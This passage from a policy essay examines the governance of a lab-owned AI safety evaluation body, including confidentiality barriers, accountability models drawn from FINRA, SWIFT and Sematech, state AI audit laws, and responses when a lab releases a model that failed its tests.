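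*Sematech* (1996), a shorter article by Irwin and Klenow, repeats their earlier estimate that most production knowledge stays inside the company that gains it, though a significant part reaches others. If the estimate is roughly right, the chipmakers did learn something useful from one another and could still protect much of what made them different.

An evaluation body might reduce spending on tests in the same way. Suppose three labs each spend $50 million a year on safety tests, then set up a shared programme that costs each of them $20 million. If each lab cuts its own testing to $20 million, the total falls from $150 million to $120 million. This is a saving if the labs were all running the same tests, but a loss if their tests were catching different faults. The founders should therefore require each lab to keep testing its own models.

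### Keeping one lab's secrets from another

Sematech's members could protect their secrets by withholding them, but a lab that submits an unreleased model for testing has to rely on information barriers inside the evaluation body because it cannot withhold the model itself.

Delaware law does not supply these barriers automatically. A shareholder-nominated director can generally see all the company's information and pass it on to that shareholder, according to Bloomberg Law's *So You've Got a Shareholder-Nominated Director, Now What*. Her duty of loyalty forbids her to harm the body, but she owes no such duty to a rival lab whose secrets the body holds. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) caution boards against limiting or excluding directors whom a large shareholder has named. If SAFA's board introduced a barrier during a dispute, the excluded lab could call it an attempt to silence its director.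 The founders should therefore agree on the barriers before the first owner director joins the board.

The safest barrier is to keep the information from her. A law journal note on a Singapore hotel case, *The Raffles Hotel Ltd. v. Malayan Banking Ltd* (1977), called it "extremely unrealistic" to expect a director appointed by a rival to erase confidential information from his memory. An evaluation body could divide what it knows about an unreleased model like this:

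| Information | Testers assigned to the model | Independent directors | Rival labs' directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Use them only on the lab's own machines | No access | No access |
| Test prompts and the model's answers | Full access | On request, for an appeal | No access while the test is in use |
| Result for each type of risk | Full access | Full access | After release |
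| Planned release date | If they need it for scheduling | If they need it for scheduling | After release |
| Security incident | Full access | Full access | The technical warning, without the lab's name |

A test result alone can reveal a lab's plans. If B's director saw that a model from A had passed its final test on 3 March, B could guess that A would release it within weeks. Removing A's name would not help much on a board of four labs. Owner directors can still supervise the body's work from totals, such as how many reviews it finished in a year and how long they took.

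The body can set up clean teams below the board. These are small groups that may see a company's secrets but cannot share them with its competitors or work for those competitors while on the team. Merging companies use them to study each other's prices and customers before a deal closes. An evaluation body with 20 testers could assign five to each of four labs. Apollo has six people for its work at OpenAI, so a team of five is realistic. But the body may employ only two specialists in biological weapons, too few to cover four teams. They could write the biology tests and let each lab's team run them, without seeing the models themselves.

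Testers can accidentally bypass a clean team by using AI tools. If they use Anthropic's model to sort thousands of answers from an unreleased OpenAI model, they send those answers to a competitor's servers. The body should run its tools on machines it controls, or at least use a service whose provider has agreed not to keep or read the data.

Access logs record who opened which file and who queried which model, and when. The body should store them where its own administrators cannot alter them, and let each lab inspect the entries for its own models. If someone on C's team opens A's results, A can ask why. The logs cannot show what a tester remembers or tells a friend, so they work best against copying. They are also sensitive, since a rival could infer from a sudden increase in queries that a release was near.

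People can take secrets with them when they change jobs. Executives at Sematech's members said that its technology had spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction", and the consortium encouraged this by borrowing members' staff and later sending them back. An evaluation body aims to prevent that kind of spread. A tester who has spent a year studying A's safeguards would be valuable to B, even if she took no documents.

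California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most clauses that would forbid testers to join an owner for a year after leaving. A promise by the labs not to hire the body's testers may also be legally risky, since in 2010 the Justice Department took Google, Apple and other technology companies to court over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. It is probably safer for an owner to promise that if it hires a tester, it will keep her away for a year from products that compete with the models she tested. The body could also offer to pay departing testers who choose to wait six months before starting at a lab.

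An auditor that no owner has chosen should test these barriers each year. It could compare the access logs with the lists of clean teams, interview former staff and try to open files without permission. It could also plant a harmless false detail in each lab's file, such as an invented name for a test version, and watch whether it appears elsewhere. The auditor should report any failure to both the lab concerned and the independent directors, because the body's managers would have a reason to keep it quiet. Since A would find it hard to prove how much a leak had cost it, the contract could fix the compensation in advance. The lab that received the secret should pay if it knew where the information came from, because A would be paying part of its own compensation if the money came from the body's ordinary budget.

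## To whom the body answers

Independent directors can outvote the owners, but someone must also be able to check the directors. A joint body is accountable to anyone who can demand reasons for its decisions and impose consequences if the reasons are bad. Many people have only one of these powers. A journalist can ask SAFA why it passed a model but cannot make it answer, while a lab can stop paying its fees without asking for an explanation.

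| Design | Owners or funders | Public regulator | Courts | Buyers of the models | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of owners | Choose every director, set the budget, can leave | No role | Hear antitrust claims and disputes about the constitution | Can ignore the body's approval | No formal power |
| Majority of independent directors | Vote on reserved matters, pay, can leave | No role, unless it appoints some directors | The same | The same | Can lobby the independent directors |
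| Outside foundation | Pay and give access under contract; can refuse to renew | Perhaps a veto over appointments | Enforce the contracts | The same | Depends on who chooses the trustees |
| Private body under a regulator, such as FINRA | Elect some directors and pay compulsory fees | Approves rules, reviews penalties, inspects | Review the regulator's decisions | Can complain to the regulator | Comments on rules; elects the politicians who choose the regulator |

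A compute body's customers are mostly its owners, so they can use an owner's powers. The buyers of a tested model have to rely on the courts. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of Good Housekeeping, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. A California appeal court let her claim of negligent misrepresentation go ahead. A company that bought a model because SAFA had approved it could try the same argument. A bystander who had never heard of the approval would find that argument much harder to make.

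### How the SEC oversees FINRA

FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, argues Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, and she thinks SAFA is unlikely to get a similar overseer. Federal securities law gives the SEC four main powers over FINRA:

- **Rules.** FINRA files its proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. A contested change can take up to 240 days. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. It can also amend FINRA's rules itself.
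- **Discipline.** A firm that FINRA penalises can appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. The firm can then go to a federal appeals court.
- **Inspections.** SEC staff can examine FINRA's records and check its work by inspecting the same brokers.
- **Sanctions.** The SEC can censure FINRA, restrict its activities, remove its directors or officers, and revoke its registration.

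Appeals against penalties protect brokers more than investors. A customer who thinks FINRA let a firm off too lightly cannot appeal, though the SEC can bring its own case against the firm. If SAFA copied only this part of the system, a lab could contest a failed test but nobody could contest a pass.

Inspections are therefore an important check on leniency, but their value depends on what the SEC's staff choose to examine. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had regularly inspected some of FINRA's programmes but had given little or no attention to its governance and executive pay. A regulator may thus overlook the arrangements that determine whose interests a joint body serves.

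### Alpine's challenge to FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has argued in court that FINRA's powers are unconstitutional. FINRA sanctioned the firm in 2022 and later opened an expedited proceeding to expel it. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* summarises Alpine's argument that FINRA is either a private body with too much government power or a part of the government whose officers were not properly appointed.

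The first argument relies on the private nondelegation doctrine. When a statute gives a private body a regulatory role, a government actor generally has to supervise it (National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News*, 2024). In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found Alpine likely to win on this point. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). FINRA could continue its proceeding in the meantime.

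The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but later challenges possible (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole complaint. She held that FINRA is a private entity and ruled for it on seven of the eight counts (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). She lacked jurisdiction over the eighth, which claimed a right to a jury trial, and the firms would have to take it directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Other brokers' challenges were still pending.

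None of this threatens SAFA as planned, because no statute gives it any power. This would matter if Congress made SAFA's approval a condition of releasing a model, the last stage of Hassabis's plan. An agency would then probably need the final say before a ban took effect.

Whether a lab may sell a model during that review would be important. Suppose SAFA fails a model in March and the agency takes four months to decide. The public bears the risk until July if the lab may sell the model while it appeals, and the lab loses four months of sales if it has to wait. Alpine could argue that expulsion would destroy its business before the SEC reached a decision, but a lab that could not release one model would still have others to sell, so a court would have less reason to suspend the ban.

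Public control of the board could create a different constitutional problem. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by statute to serve public goals and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If Congress set up SAFA the same way, its senior officers might need the formal appointments that Alpine said FINRA's officers lacked. One or two publicly appointed directors on a board of nine would probably not have this effect.

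### Persuasion at SWIFT

Central banks have mostly overseen SWIFT without powers like the SEC's. The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), a set of large industrial countries, formalised the arrangement in 1997, according to Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. SWIFT describes the central banks' main instrument as "moral suasion", which means that they explain what they want and expect the company to cooperate.

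SWIFT has good reason to cooperate because several of these central banks also supervise the commercial banks that own it. A supervisor that thinks SWIFT is unsafe can ask those banks why they depend on it so heavily.

In 2016 hackers used fraudulent SWIFT orders to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They broke in through the bank's own systems, not SWIFT's core network. The IMF's *Belgium Encouraged to Continue Strengthening Oversight of Critical Payments Node* (2018) advised Belgium to consider giving its central bank additional regulatory and supervisory powers over SWIFT. Belgium's 2025 law forced SWIFT to change its board, which suggests that lawmakers thought persuasion was not always enough.

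CAISI could try to persuade SAFA in the same way, but it has much less influence because it doesn't regulate the labs or their main customers. The government could refuse to buy models that SAFA had not tested properly, though this would affect only labs that want federal contracts.

### Could SAFA be the legal auditor?

State laws create some outside accountability for the labs themselves. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

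| Law | Outside audit of frontier labs | Could a body owned by labs audit one of its owners? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year from 2028 | No, if the labs hold shares in it; doubtful if it is a non-profit |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Probably not as a state-designated verifier |
| California AB 1405 | Not required; sets rules for auditors from 2029 | Almost certainly not for an audit under California law |
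| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Not required | Yes, as a voluntary tester |
| Federal bills | Some would require one | Depends on the final text |

Only Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

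A share company owned by the labs would fail this rule. If SAFA were a non-profit, its founders could argue that a vote is not a financial interest, but the argument would be weak because SAFA's whole budget would come from its members' fees. The rule does not cover ties to the developer's rivals, so it would let a body owned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic audit Meta. Meta would be unlikely to choose that body if it had alternatives, but Latham & Watkins expects the pool of qualified auditors to be small at first.

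California's SB 813 directs a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control and does not depend on it for operations or management, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A body with a board made up of its owners would have great difficulty meeting that description. A body with a mostly independent board might still fail if it ran its tests on the labs' computers. Each designated organisation must report changes in its governance and funding to the agency and the legislature every year, and the agency can withdraw the designation over conflicts of interest.

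SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, but no developer has to use one of these organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that under an earlier draft, a court would have presumed that the developer of a privately certified model took reasonable care unless an injured plaintiff showed otherwise. The final version treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The change is sensible because the presumption would have made a lenient certifier valuable to developers.

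AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits needed for compliance with California law. The bill's independence rules, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bar an auditor from having a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An auditor also may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design for the client, so SAFA could not write a lab's safety procedures and then audit them. SAFA also could not assign anyone who had worked on the subject of the audit at the lab in the previous 12 months, which would exclude many loaned engineers. Licensed accounting firms can follow their own professional standards instead.

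SAFA could still influence the law without being an auditor. California and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, and SAFA's standards would be an obvious choice. California and New York also require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A lab could name SAFA in that description even if SAFA did not meet the Illinois test of independence.

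Tam lists several bipartisan proposals in Congress, including ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. One bill, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the testing programme in the Department of Energy, which would leave SAFA little to do. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Australia has announced a regulator and compulsory independent evaluations, but it had published no draft law by mid-November (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).

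### When an owner releases a failed model

Suppose labs A, B and C each pay $10 million of an evaluation body's $30 million budget. The testers find that A's new model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, which the body's standard forbids. A thinks the test is flawed and releases the model anyway. Unless the law requires models to pass, the body cannot stop the release under any of the three designs below.

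When the owners make up the board, the testers, the chief executive and A learn the result first. If the body protects confidential information properly, B's and C's directors learn it only after the release. They can then outvote A and publish the result, which might win them some of A's customers. But if the three labs prefer to be lenient with each other, they could easily agree on a vague statement that testing continues.

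If expulsion is a reserved matter that needs 75 per cent of the votes, A can veto its own expulsion unless the constitution bars it from voting. A can also threaten to withhold its third of the budget.

On a board of nine with five independent directors, the independents can publish a result even if every owner objects, provided publication is an ordinary board decision. If the founders have made it a reserved matter, the owners can block it. An owner that objects cannot easily dismiss directors who have protected terms, but it can refuse to renew its funding or leave, and it could sue the body for revealing confidential information. A lawsuit that cost $3 million to defend would use up a tenth of the annual budget, so the membership contract should include the labs' advance consent to publication and bar claims over honest findings.

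**An outside foundation** has the most freedom to publish, if its contract allows it. A has no vote on the report and no director to lobby the others. But A is not a member, so the foundation cannot expel it, and publicity is the only penalty. A can respond by withholding its next model from the testers once the contract ends. The foundation could then report that A had stopped submitting models, which would give buyers some information but would not replace the missing test.

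State law can add a small penalty if A has promised in its published framework to obey the body's results. From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The promise may matter more under federal law, because the FTC could treat breaking it as a deceptive practice.

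The public might also learn about the failure from A itself. Before deploying a new model, a large developer in Illinois must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving the model to the testers does not count as deployment under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, at least in the version the Senate passed, so A's duty to publish would begin only with the release. But A would write the summary and could describe the failed test as one disputed result among many.

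A tester who wanted to warn the public would have little legal protection. Illinois protects certain employees of developers who report serious dangers, but the tester works for the evaluation body. California's AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report that the auditor has broken its rules, but the tester's complaint would be about the lab. The body's constitution could let testers take an unpublished test failure to the independent directors and then, if the directors do not act within a fixed period, to a named public official.

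### Representing the public

Austin objects that a handful of executives and officials are deciding in private meetings how to govern AI. She argues any structure must be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites one poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and another in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The polls show strong demand for outside rules, but people who want independent standards may not care whether members of the public sit on the board that writes them.

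Supporters of expert control can reply that public participation would slow the work. If SAFA copied the SEC's process for contested rules, a new test could take eight months, and several new models might appear in that time. Debating the exact questions in public would also ruin a held-out test.

This reply is convincing for the details of a test but less so for the threshold. A biologist can judge whether a model's answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but she has no special authority to decide how much extra risk the public should accept in exchange for a useful product. SAFA could therefore publish proposed thresholds for 30 days of comment while keeping the test questions secret. It could adopt urgent changes at once and let them expire after six months unless the board confirmed them after considering the comments.

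California's SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The requirement probably reflects a need for people who understand the technology, but it also lets the labs' employees help write the criteria for judging their own auditors.

A single public board seat would not change much. Founders could instead choose a panel of perhaps 30 people by lot, pay them for their time and give them independent technical advice. The panel could question the board about thresholds, and the board would have to answer in public within 30 days. To impose consequences, the panel would also need a power such as choosing two of the independent directors or requiring an outside review of a model that the body had passed.
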